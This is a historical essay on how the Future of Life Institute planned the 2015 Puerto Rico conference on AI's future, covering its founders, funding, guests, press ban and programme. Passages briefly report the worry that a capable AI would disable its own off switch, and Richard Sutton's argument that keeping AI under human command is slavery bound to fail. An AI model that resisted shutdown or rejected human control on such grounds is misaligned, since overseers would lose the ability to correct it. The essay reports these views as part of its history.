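# How the 2015 Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI was conceived and planned

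## How the Future of Life Institute began and why it turned to AI researchers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit less than a year old, organised a closed conference on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", brought together about 80 people, including AI researchers from universities and companies, economists, legal scholars, philosophers and several writers who had been warning about AI for years. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the goal of the conference was to find research directions that could "help maximize the future benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls".

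Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the conference's chief organiser, gave the fullest account of the planning in the first chapter and epilogue of *Life 3.0* (2017), a popular book on AI. He was writing two years after the event, about a project he regarded as a triumph. Other founders have also given accounts, and some notices from 2014 survive. These sources fit Tegmark's sequence of events, but AI is less central in their descriptions of FLI's first months.

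### Two groups with little contact

In early 2014, most people who built or studied AI systems gave little professional attention to what would happen if machines became as capable as people. The few who did write about it mostly worked outside AI departments. Tegmark names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Michael Vassar and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who became one of their main donors, explained the worry in a conversation published by the online magazine Edge. A very capable system could do harm without being hostile, by very competently steering the world towards something people do not quite want, and it would have a reason to disable its own off switch. Some of these thinkers also expected an intelligence explosion, a conjectured period of very rapid growth in capability set off by an AI able to improve AI. Work on the problem is now called AI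 safety research, which aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably do what people want.

These thinkers worked through three organisations. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which focused on technical problems. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, founded in 2005. More recently, Tallinn had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. Both university centres studied existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) from several technologies.

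According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year*, published in the summer of 2015, fewer than five people had been working full-time a year earlier on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match those of its makers. MIRI published that figure the day before it opened a fundraiser, and the count depends on what one includes, but nobody at the time described the field as anything but very small.

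Tegmark gives several reasons why AI researchers stayed away. Many were busy making their systems work. Some took talk of risk for scaremongering by people who wanted to hold AI back. Others thought the question premature. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former MIT professor, told Tegmark at a party in December 2014 that human-level AI would certainly not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. When Tegmark asked by email whether he meant 99% sure, Brooks replied, "No wimpy 99%. 100%." Some enthusiasts did expect such machines, perhaps within decades, but felt sure that the result would be good.

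The reason most relevant to a conference was that many of the AI researchers Tegmark knew who had some concern hesitated to voice it, because they feared looking like alarmist technophobes. Tegmark gives no names or numbers, and people who keep quiet are hard to count. But if he was right, opinion in the field looked more settled in public than it was in private, and a meeting where respected colleagues raised the subject first could change what others felt able to say.

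### The panel of 2008–2009

AI researchers had examined the question once before, on their own initiative. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's leading scientific society, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including none of the three outsiders whom Tegmark names. After several months of discussing the subject by email and phone, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the site partly for its symbolism, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on how to handle the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms.

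In an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) described a group largely unmoved by the outsiders' fears, with "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup on these questions wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and to turn attention back to nearer problems. Two other subgroups discussed some of those problems, including privacy, criminal uses of AI, legal liability for the decisions of autonomous systems, and machines that imitate emotion. Horvitz and Selman also limited the comparison with 1975. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments with a new and fast-moving technique, whereas AI researchers in 2009 openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

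Even so, the panel's members agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" properly and estimate how likely one was. A good deal of later AI safety research fits under those two headings. Sceptical researchers had therefore already endorsed part of the work that FLI later promoted, while rejecting the alarm that usually came with it.

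By the time of the Puerto Rico conference, Selman, one of the panel's chairs, thought the mood had shifted. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk at the conference, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years later, he reported, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically, though he offered no survey to support this. The main cause, he said, was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For decades researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods that depended on perceptual input from some other source, and machines could now provide it. Selman also pointed to the success of deep neural networks, which many in the field had given up on, and to commercial investment on a scale new to AI. He added that researchers who now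 saw human-level AI approaching had no consensus on what to do about it.

In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the origins of that long-running project, which Stanford hosts, to the panel's work. Horvitz and Selman both joined the scientific organising committee of the Puerto Rico conference, and five of the 25 panel members, including Selman, appear in the conference's group photograph. FLI could therefore draw on senior people who had already spent months thinking about the question.

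### Five founders

FLI began with a New Year's resolution. Since learning about the nuclear arms race at fourteen, Tegmark had worried that the power of technology was outgrowing people's wisdom in managing it. For 2014 he resolved not to complain about anything without thinking seriously about what he could do about it. During his January tour for his first book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, he and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, planned a nonprofit that would help steer technology. She insisted on a positive name, as far as possible from a "Doom & Gloom Institute". The Oxford centre had already taken "Future of Humanity", so they chose "Future of Life", which they also thought was more inclusive.

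On 22 January the tour reached Santa Cruz, California, where over dinner the couple persuaded an old friend, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, to join them. Aguirre and Tegmark already ran the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research on basic questions in physics, and had done so for more than a decade by the time of Tegmark's book. The new institute therefore had two founders who knew how to run a small scientific charity and award grants.

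Aguirre remembers the period more calmly than Tegmark does. He told the podcast host Filan (2025) that he, Tegmark and a few others had started to think about transformative technologies in general and how to steer them. He recalled that AI was "just starting to work a little bit", and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle the full range of human intellectual tasks, seemed decades away at least, so the subject was "pleasantly abstract". He started the forecasting site Metaculus at the same time, partly to serve FLI, because he thought steering the future requires some idea of what it may hold.

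About a week after the Santa Cruz dinner, Tegmark visited DeepMind's London offices at the invitation of Demis Hassabis, who had co-founded the AI company. Google had just bought it for about $650 million. Tegmark found the firm far larger than he had expected. He writes that seeing so many able people working towards AGI gave him "a visceral feeling that success was a real possibility".

The next evening Tegmark described the plan to Tallinn over Skype, and within an hour Tallinn had agreed to help pay for it. Tallinn had become interested in AI risk in 2009, when a lawsuit kept him from his usual work at Skype and he began reading Yudkowsky. He told Edge that he first donated money, then turned to what he called "cross-pollination", introducing the various organisations to one another and helping them coordinate. He therefore brought FLI contacts with people already working on AI risk as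 well as money.

The last of the five was Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student and International Mathematical Olympiad silver medallist who had also founded a shared house for about a dozen young idealists. Tegmark wanted somebody to lead a team of volunteers, so he and Chita-Tegmark invited her over for sushi, and she agreed before the end of the meal. Judging by the dates in his book, this was in early February. The Future of Life Institute at first ran on volunteers, and Krakovna coordinated them.

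Tegmark treats that dinner as the birth of FLI. The founders incorporated it on 23 May, and FLI's *Our history* gives May 2014 as the founding date. None of the five was an AI researcher by profession at the time, and three had trained in physics, including Tallinn, who studied it at university. Their backgrounds became an obstacle when they tried to invite leading AI researchers to a meeting.

### Choosing AI, and going public

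FLI's first meeting was a brainstorming session at the Tegmarks' house on 15 March 2014, with about thirty students, professors and other thinkers from the Boston area. They discussed AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. Tegmark reports broad agreement that all four deserved attention, but that the first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. He doesn't describe the debate, so it is unclear who argued for the other causes or what settled the matter. One plausible reason for the choice is that a small new organization could contribute most in AI safety, because only a handful of people worked on it while the other three causes already had large research fields and public campaigns.

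The first project came from Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate and colleague of Tegmark's in the MIT physics department, who suggested an opinion article that would make the issue harder to ignore. Tegmark recruited two more authors, the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Russell, whom Tegmark had not yet met, had co-written the standard AI textbook and was the only AI researcher of the four. Moss (2014) noted that May that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on CSER's advisory board, so the group was closer to the existing organisations than the book suggests.

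*The New York Times* and many other American newspapers rejected the article. Tegmark then posted it on his blog at *The Huffington Post*, and the site's founder, Arianna Huffington, put it at the top of the front page. Singularity Weblog's *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion* dates the posting to 19 April. *The Independent* published the article in Britain on 1 May as *Stephen Hawking*, under a headline that named only the most famous of its authors.

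The four began with the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, and warned against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They expected enormous benefits and described risks on three timescales: autonomous weapons in the near term, then economic upheaval, and later machines that could repeatedly improve their own design. They argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, but "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They then imagined a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would answer by promising to leave the lights on, they wrote, yet the world was treating AI in roughly that way. They said little serious research was going on outside a few nonprofit institutes, and listed CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. FLI had held its first meeting less than seven weeks earlier and had produced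 no research.

Tegmark credits the article with setting off a wave of media coverage that lasted for the rest of 2014. It was probably one of several causes. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described as a surprise bestseller, came out later that year, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, began to speak publicly about AI. Some of the attention was critical. Singularity Weblog reported that one enthusiast coined the term "Hawking Fallacy" for any fear of human-level AI, which the enthusiast believed would almost certainly be benevolent. An opinion article could draw attention to the subject, but it gave AI researchers no chance to respond or to work out what they could usefully do.

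FLI launched publicly on 24 May in a lecture hall at MIT, where the actor Alan Alda moderated a panel called "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks". Tegmark (2014), in *FLI launch event @ MIT*, listed a wide range of topics. George Church spoke on synthetic biology, Ting Wu on personal genetics, Andrew McAfee of MIT on the economic effects of new technology, Wilczek on near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn on long-term AI. A week later, CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quoted FLI's mission statement, which included the phrase "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future" and mentioned no particular technology. Whatever the March meeting had decided, FLI still presented itself as an institute for technology in general, and nobody on stage at its launch came from an AI department.

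The founders regarded FLI as a sister organisation to MIRI, FHI and CSER, but with a different role. MIRI had chosen to concentrate on technical research and leave outreach to the others. FLI's volunteers and its connections at Harvard and MIT made it better suited to outreach than to research. Soon after the launch, its planned projects included improving Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk and bringing AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines and make AI safety more mainstream.

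The second of these grew into the conference. Aguirre told Filan that FLI's early role was to get academics, companies, nonprofits and a few policymakers talking "before any of them were talking to each other". Tegmark describes a narrower aim of gathering the world's leading AI researchers in one place to clear up misunderstandings, find common ground and make plans. He does not say when the founders decided on this, but they spent most of the rest of 2014 on it after the launch.

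## Setting the aim and persuading AI researchers to come

After FLI's launch in May 2014, the founders needed a purpose for the meeting that leading AI researchers could accept. They wanted to move the conversation about AI safety "from worrying to working", as Tegmark put it in *Life 3.0*. The guests would agree on concrete research projects that could start right away, instead of bickering over how worried to be.

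That phrase dates from 2017, and the wording from 2015 is blander. On 11 January 2015, six days after the meeting ended, Galef (2015), in *AI Conference*, told FLI's readers that the goal was to find research directions that would bring benefits and avoid pitfalls. Conn (2015), in *2015*, FLI's review of its year, repeated this almost word for word. Neither used the slogan, but the idea behind it was already there. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), an answer to Edge's annual question, Tegmark wrote that the most interesting question about AI "isn't what we think about it, but what we do about it". All these statements were made after the meeting, when the organisers knew how well it had gone, so they are only indirect evidence of what Tegmark told people when inviting them.

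FLI's two public notices mention only the search for research directions, but in his book Tegmark calls making AI safety research mainstream "a key goal" of the conference. He hoped that agreement on useful projects would encourage researchers to take them up and perhaps persuade somebody to fund them. Tegmark was open about his own views, and ended his Edge answer by predicting that the arrival of machines that truly think would be the most important event in human history, and possibly the worst. Guests did not have to share that opinion to take part.

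### Why research was easier to agree on than danger

In his main argument for this approach, Tegmark compares safety research to home insurance. Homeowners can have good reason to buy a policy even if they don't expect a fire, as long as the chance of one is not negligible. Similarly, a modest research programme makes sense if it costs less than the probability of serious harm multiplied by the size of the harm and by the share of it that research could prevent. If the programme is cheap and the possible harm very large, somebody who puts the probability at 2% and somebody who puts it at 40% can both support it.

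The aim was also broad enough to include work that people wanted for other reasons. Even the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009 had favoured work on verifying complex systems. A researcher who cared only about self-driving cars could want the same work as one who feared superintelligence. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark thinks even Ng could want this work. According to Tegmark, Ng cares about AI safety but gives priority to nearer problems because he expects human-level AI to take much longer.

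The insurance argument gives someone like Brooks, who put the chance of human-level AI in Tegmark's lifetime at zero, no reason to support the research unless it also brings benefits sooner. The argument also leaves out any harm beyond the money spent. Ng told Tegmark that worrying about AI risk was a potentially harmful distraction that could slow the field down. If so, even a small programme might do damage by making the worry respectable.

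A broad aim can also make agreement hard to interpret. The charity evaluator GiveWell, which sent somebody to Puerto Rico, had this difficulty with the open letter that came out of the conference. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), its staff wrote that they were uncertain how far the signatories saw themselves as supporting research on losing control of advanced AI, which was one of many items in the accompanying list of priorities.

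### Unknown hosts and a controversial subject

Tegmark writes that FLI's founders knew it would be hard to attract "such an illustrious crowd" to a conference on a controversial topic run by outsiders they didn't know. A physicist's reputation counted for little with AI researchers, and those most worth inviting had the most to lose from being associated with alarmism. To make the trip pleasant and safe, FLI offered free attendance at a beach resort and kept journalists out. It also chose the least alarming title the organisers could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", which puts opportunities first and does not mention safety, risk or superintelligence. *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (Wired, 2015) called the title "optimistic".

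Tegmark considers the partnership with Stuart Russell the most important step. The two had already written the Hawking article together when they first met, in a Paris café in June 2014. Russell had held a visiting research chair in the city since 2012. He told Tegmark that progress in AI had persuaded him that human-level systems were a real possibility this century. He was hopeful, but thought a good outcome depended on answering some very hard questions first, and wanted research to start early enough to have the answers when people needed them. Risk-focused thinkers had been saying much the same for years, but a large part of the field had learned the subject from Russell's textbook, which has appeared in 13 languages.

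Tegmark credits Russell with making it possible to add AI leaders from universities and companies to the organising committee. Russell also helped draft the research priorities document. He gave the review talk on the long-term future of AI on the opening morning, the day before *Superintelligence* author Bostrom spoke. In his slides, Russell asked "What if we succeed?" and answered that success would be the biggest event in human history, and that it was important that it not be the last. He also reused the alien message from the Hawking article. The audience laughed loudly when he mentioned the belief that only people ignorant of AI worry about it, though they would probably have received the same line less well from a physicist.

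Tegmark phoned or Skyped large numbers of AI researchers to assemble what he calls a critical mass, enough participants to attract the others. A researcher who was already nervous about voicing concern and accepted early risked joining a gathering of cranks. Each respected name on the list reduced that risk, so later invitations should have been easier to accept. Tegmark does not say who accepted first, how many people he called or how many refused.

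### The scientific organising committee

The eleven members of the scientific organising committee were in effect the first names on that list. Nine came from AI. Four held university posts: Russell at Berkeley, Selman at Cornell, Francesca Rossi at Padova and Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London. Rossi was also president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific bodies. The other five worked in companies, four of them at Google. Peter Norvig was Google's director of research and Russell's co-author on the textbook, and Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were the founders of DeepMind, which Google had bought that January. The fifth was Horvitz at Microsoft. The remaining two committee members were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, both from MIT.

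The committee list gave no one's affiliation as MIRI, FHI or CSER. An AI researcher reading it would have seen colleagues rather than the people whose warnings the field had been ignoring. This suited the organisers' purpose, though Tegmark does not say they planned it.

However, the committee consisted largely of people whom AI researchers respected and who already took the long-term questions seriously. Legg had written a doctorate on theoretical models of superintelligent machines, and Shanahan had just finished a book called *The Technological Singularity*. Russell and Tegmark sat on CSER's advisory board. Tallinn had known Hassabis since 2011, when, according to Wired, he introduced himself after a talk while looking for a convert to AI safety. He invested in DeepMind soon afterwards. Russell and Selman also became research advisers to MIRI, but only in the summer of 2015.

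The three risk organisations helped behind the scenes. The Future of Life Institute lists CSER among the sources of funding and organisational support, and *The future of artificial intelligence*, a blog post from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, describes the two organisations as joint organisers. The Future of Humanity Institute's website (2015) lists an "Organizer / technical agenda author" of the conference, and Tegmark singles out FHI's Daniel Dewey among those who worked on the research priorities. János Kramár, one of the seven local organisers, had been a visiting fellow at MIRI's forerunner and had run two MIRI-affiliated workshops in Boston in 2014.

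### Who came

Unlike the AAAI panel, the conference brought together AI researchers and risk-focused thinkers, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. This was a gamble, because a quarrel could have confirmed each side's view of the other. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, came expecting to spend his time defending the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Wired called the conference "an unprecedented meeting of the minds".

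The participant booklet, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), has biographies of 77 people. Each person appears once in the table, classified by the main current work in their biography, or by the conference programme or known affiliations where the biography is unclear. Graduate students in AI are grouped with the universities. Google employees who work on law, policy or communications do not count as AI researchers.

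| Group | People | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI in universities | 19 | Stuart Russell, Tom Mitchell, Richard Sutton |
| AI in companies | 11 | Demis Hassabis, Ilya Sutskever, Dileep George |
| Risk organisations, including FLI | 18 | Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Huw Price |
| Economics and business research | 5 | Erik Brynjolfsson, Robin Hanson |
| Law, policy and ethics | 9 | Ryan Calo, David Vladeck, Wendell Wallach |
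| Others | 15 | Elon Musk, Vernor Vinge, Christof Koch |

The 18 people from risk organisations were five each from MIRI, FHI and FLI, and three from CSER, counting Tallinn there. Some placements are debatable. Hanson, an economist, was also a research associate at FHI. Toby Ord's biography describes only work on population ethics, and Vassar had left MIRI's forerunner for a medical company. Adding all three to this group would bring it to 21. On any reasonable count, AI researchers were the largest group but not a majority, and there were fewer than two of them for every person from a risk organisation, whereas in the field at large the ratio was probably thousands to one.

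The booklet is also an imperfect record of attendance. The conference photograph has 79 names, and seven of those people, including the writer Sam Harris, have no biography in the booklet. A reader of *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was puzzled that Harris was missing from the list. Five people with biographies are not in the photograph. Horvitz and Norvig are in neither the photograph nor the biographies, so at least two of the eleven committee members seem not to have attended.

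Seven of the 11 company researchers worked at Google or DeepMind, and two at Vicarious, a Californian start-up. The booklet lists nobody from Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu, although Wired named those three alongside Google as the companies hiring AI researchers at an unprecedented rate.

### Testing the guest list

The organisers also invited people who did not share their fears. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards), gave one of the four opening reviews. In his slides, titled *Creating Human-level AI*, he put the chance of human-level AI at 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, with a 10% chance that it would never come. He thought people were unlikely to be able to resist or control it, and that the hard problem was how to share power. He considered keeping intelligent machines under human command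 a form of slavery, which was both wrong and likely to fail, because superintelligent slaves would become superintelligent adversaries. "Nevertheless, many here are trying to make slavery work", one slide reads. His advice to humanity began with "Lose your sense of entitlement". In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, he called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and argued against centralised control based on fear.

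This directly attacked the premise of much AI safety research, and FLI gave it a prominent place. But Sutton agreed with the risk-focused thinkers that human-level AI was probably coming within decades. Researchers who rejected that forecast were harder to find in Puerto Rico. Ng, Brooks and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, are in neither the booklet nor the photograph. Two critics whom The New Yorker quoted later that year are also missing from both: Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and Jaron Lanier of Microsoft, who thought the dispute was really about religion.

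The organisers have published nothing that shows whether any of the five received an invitation. Tegmark's account of his conversation with Brooks that December does not mention one. They may have declined, had other plans or never been asked. Some researchers who doubted that human-level AI would arrive soon did attend. The organisers asked the AI researchers at the meeting when human-level AI would have at least an even chance of existing. The median answer was 2055, but a few guessed hundreds of years or more.

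Even so, agreement among these guests is weak evidence about the field as a whole. People came by invitation, as an attendee's entry on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) confirms, and FLI did not publicise the conference until it was over. Those who thought the subject silly had less reason to give up the first weekend of January for it. To use made-up numbers, if one AI researcher in five took long-term risk seriously, and such people were four times as likely as the rest to be invited and accept, half of those who came would take the risk seriously before anyone had given a talk. Soares was struck by how quickly a consensus formed in Puerto Rico, but either good arguments or the choice of guests could have produced it.

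Tegmark did not always allow for this. In his Edge answer, he argued that human-level AI in our lifetime should not be dismissed, because most of the AI researchers at the conference put the odds above 50%. But these were about thirty people who had agreed to spend a weekend on the question. GiveWell was more careful. Its staff looked for sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. They attended the conference, approached senior computer scientists and read published criticism, and found the arguments largely unconvincing.

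The organisers had a reasonable case for starting with people who were willing to talk, although Tegmark never defends the guest list this way. They wanted to start research, which a few dozen respected people can do without speaking for their profession. Tegmark also believed that the press had exaggerated the disagreement by publishing each side's most provocative lines, and that a meeting built around common ground would correct this better than another debate. He reports that many researchers began to feel comfortable with the topic once they realised they were part of a growing community of peers. A larger group of determined sceptics might have prevented that, though it would also have forced the others to answer the objection that safety work was a distraction. FLI later invited a wider range of people. Ng and LeCun are in the group photograph from its next AI conference, at Asilomar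 in January 2017, but Brooks is not.

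## Money, place, rules and programme

In early 2014, Jaan Tallinn agreed over Skype to support FLI and promised up to $100,000 a year. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark credits Tallinn's generosity with making the conference free to attend. He also recalls Tallinn joking after the conference that FLI was the best investment he had ever made.

### Who paid, and how much

Everyone who mentions the funding names Tallinn as a source, but accounts differ on whether anyone else contributed and on who organised the meeting. On its conference page, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits "funding and organizational support" to Tallinn, FLI and CSER together, without specifying who provided which.

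Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, attended the conference and wrote an article about it. The version CRASSH published the week the open letter came out names FLI and CSER as joint organisers and credits the funding to "CSER's Jaan Tallinn". FLI's own version, posted on 1 February, names FLI as the only organiser and credits the funding to "FLI and CSER's Jaan Tallinn". This could mean that FLI and Tallinn both paid, or that Tallinn belonged to both institutions.

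The second reading is probably right. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) thanks Tallinn for having "single handedly funded" the conference, and thanks four other donors for helping with everything else. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER, so either could call him its own. The evidence suggests that FLI organised the meeting. None of the seven local organisers came from CSER, and an attendee's entry on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) describes the meeting simply as an FLI conference. CSER may have helped with contacts or advice, but none of these sources describes what it did.

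The conference's exact cost is not public. FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015, 5% of it on conferences, "mainly" the one in Puerto Rico. That is about $145,000 for all its conferences, or at most about $1,800 for each of the 79 participants in FLI's count. According to *Future of Life Institute — General Support*, a March 2016 report by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, FLI expected its next AI safety conference to cost a similar amount, at least $150,000.

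FLI's tax filings don't settle the matter, because the summaries in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, an entry in a public database of American nonprofits, have no separate line for conferences. They do show that FLI spent only $22,410 in 2014 and ended the year with net assets of $178,919, so it must have paid most of its share of the bill in 2015. If Tallinn paid the hotel or the airlines directly, the true total was higher than FLI's figures suggest. Even $145,000 is more than he had promised for any one year, though two years of his promised funding would have covered it.

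The filings also list FLI's total expenses for 2015 as about $1.7 million, compared with $2.9 million in the annual report. The difference is probably due to some research grants that came from a separate fund, which the Silicon Valley Community Foundation managed for FLI.

Because Tallinn was the only donor, FLI did not have to persuade several donors to fund a controversial meeting. He was also a founder of the institute, a long-standing supporter of work on AI risk and one of the speakers. He was not on the scientific organising committee or the list of local organisers, and there is no account of him influencing the programme.

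### A beach resort in January

Guests arrived in San Juan by the evening of Friday 2 January 2015 and left after lunch on Monday 5 January. Some later accounts date the conference to January 2014, before FLI existed.

Tegmark saw the warm beach resort simply as a way to persuade people to come. Puerto Rico had no symbolic associations for scientists, unlike Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met.

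He doesn't explain the date any further, but it had advantages. Many universities are not yet teaching in early January, and a weekend meeting takes company staff away from work for only a day or two. But people had to travel straight after New Year, which must have been harder for those with young families. A resort also keeps people together, whereas guests at a conference in Boston or San Francisco could have gone back to their offices between talks.

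The seven local organisers were Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, János Kramár, Richard Mallah, Max Tegmark and Susan Young. They included four of FLI's five founders, all except Tallinn. FLI had no salaried staff in 2014 or 2015, according to ProPublica's data. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) noted that this kept expenses low but called an all-volunteer organisation "somewhat risky", giving the example that FLI ran its later grants programme without a public relations professional. GiveWell also remarked that FLI had organised the conference quickly.

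Only some of the volunteers' work is on record. Tegmark recruited guests and moderated the session on the intelligence explosion. Kramár and Mallah helped draft the research priorities document, and Mallah, who had a full-time job at the software company Cambridge Semantics, also sat on a panel. Aguirre took the group photograph and was added to it afterwards. There is no record of who handled the hotel, travel or meals, or of what Young did.

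### Keeping the meeting private

FLI admitted no journalists, held the meeting under the Chatham House Rule and did not announce it until it was over. In a short notice published afterwards, FLI said the first two rules were meant to allow "candid and constructive discussions".

Tegmark's book gives two more reasons for excluding the press. In the first chapter, the ban is one of the inducements offered to nervous invitees. In the epilogue, he attributes it to media coverage of an MIT event in October 2014. Elon Musk, who had already agreed to come to Puerto Rico, spent an hour at the event discussing space exploration. At the end, a student asked an unrelated question about AI, and Musk's answer included the words "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon". Most of the media reported only that line, generally without the context. Tegmark concluded that journalists had an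 incentive to highlight divisions just as FLI was trying to highlight common ground.

These explanations are compatible, but they may date from different stages of the planning. If FLI decided on the ban only after the MIT event, as the epilogue implies, then Musk, and probably others, had agreed to attend before there was a ban. Tegmark is also a little hard on the press. Musk did compare AI to a demon in front of more than a thousand people, and it was newsworthy that the head of two technology companies had done so. FLI had welcomed press attention in the spring, when the Hawking article reached the top of *The Huffington Post*.

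The Chatham House Rule normally lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting, provided they do not reveal who said it or who else was there. FLI's version was stricter about repeating what people said. The conference page promised that "nobody's talks or statements will be shared without their permission". FLI was less strict about attendance, and later published the list of participants. Tegmark also used the rule to keep Musk's donation out of the news for several days.

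No organiser has explained why FLI kept quiet about the conference beforehand. An announcement would probably have brought requests from journalists, especially with Musk on the guest list. It would also have tied researchers publicly to the meeting before they knew whether it would be any good.

A serious objection to this secrecy is that the people whose jobs and safety were at stake could neither listen nor take part. The guests discussed whether machines would take people's jobs, who should be liable when autonomous systems cause harm, and whether humanity could keep control of very capable AI. Shortly after describing the press ban, Tegmark writes that the conversation is about "the collective future of all of us" and "shouldn't be limited to AI researchers". Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in his article that the public needed to be represented in both the discussions and the decisions. Neither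 was criticising the conference, but it did not provide what they asked for. The programme lists no speaker or panellist from a government, a trade union or a consumer group. It does list Google's general counsel, Kent Walker, on a panel about how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers".

The organisers could defend keeping reporters out by saying that the meeting had no power to decide anything, and that some of the researchers they most wanted would otherwise have stayed away or said less. This argument is reasonable for a discussion of superintelligence, because researchers feared looking foolish on the subject. It is weaker for the session on law, where the speakers risked little embarrassment and the companies had an interest in the outcome. The secrecy also meant that everyone else had to rely on the participants, mainly the organisers, to learn how far the guests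 had actually agreed.

Galef (2015) told subscribers about the conference in *January 2015 Newsletter* on 1 February, and by then many of the speakers had posted their talks. FLI's conference page now has the full programme, the participants' biographies and slides for 13 of the 17 speakers, all except Musk, Demis Hassabis and two lawyers, Ryan Calo and David Vladeck. The page has no recordings or minutes of the panels or the discussions on the beach, where people who disagreed had the most chance to answer one another.

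### Five sessions and a beach

The programme had five three-hour sessions. In the first, four speakers each reviewed one of the conference's themes, and each theme then had its own session.

| Session | Speakers | Other panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday morning: overview | Ryan Calo, Erik Brynjolfsson, Richard Sutton, Stuart Russell | None listed |
| Saturday afternoon: economic impact | Andrew McAfee, James Manyika, Michael Osborne | Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson, Robin Hanson, Scott Phoenix |
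| Sunday morning: human-level AI | Demis Hassabis, Dileep George, Tom Mitchell | Joscha Bach, Francesca Rossi, Richard Mallah, Richard Sutton |
| Sunday afternoon: intelligence explosion | Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk | Shane Legg, Murray Shanahan, Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Monday morning: law and ethics | Joshua Greene, Heather Roff Perkins, David Vladeck | Ryan Calo, Tom Dietterich, Kent Walker |

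The event may have differed from the plan in places. Tegmark's list of the people on stage at the end of Sunday afternoon includes Mallah but not Tallinn.

The economics session was about what people could do now to gain the "economic bounty" from AI while limiting unwanted effects on the labour market. Of its three speakers, McAfee and Osborne came from universities and Manyika from the consultancy McKinsey.

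On Sunday morning the subject was whether, when and how human-level AI would arrive. One possible route was whole brain emulation, which means reproducing the workings of a brain in software. The organisers asked people to save questions about what would happen afterwards, whether machines would have goals, and ethics until four o'clock. This let people compare forecasts without first agreeing on whether the prospect was good or bad.

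The session on the intelligence explosion was subtitled "science or fiction?", which left room for the scepticism the AAAI panel had expressed in 2009. The organisers were less neutral in their questions, asking what the likely outcomes were and what people could do now to make a good one more probable. They also asked how to keep a very capable system within set limits (containment) and whether "friendly AI", a superintelligence whose goals match those of humans, was possible.

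Monday's session returned to problems that lawyers could already foresee. The programme included a joke that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual US road deaths, their makers would get 16,000 lawsuits instead of 16,000 thank-you notes. The session also covered criminal uses of AI and the rules for military and financial systems.

In a typical session, a few speakers each gave a 20-minute talk and then joined a panel. Panellists who had not given a talk made brief remarks before the general discussion. Three talks took an hour, which left up to two hours for everything else.

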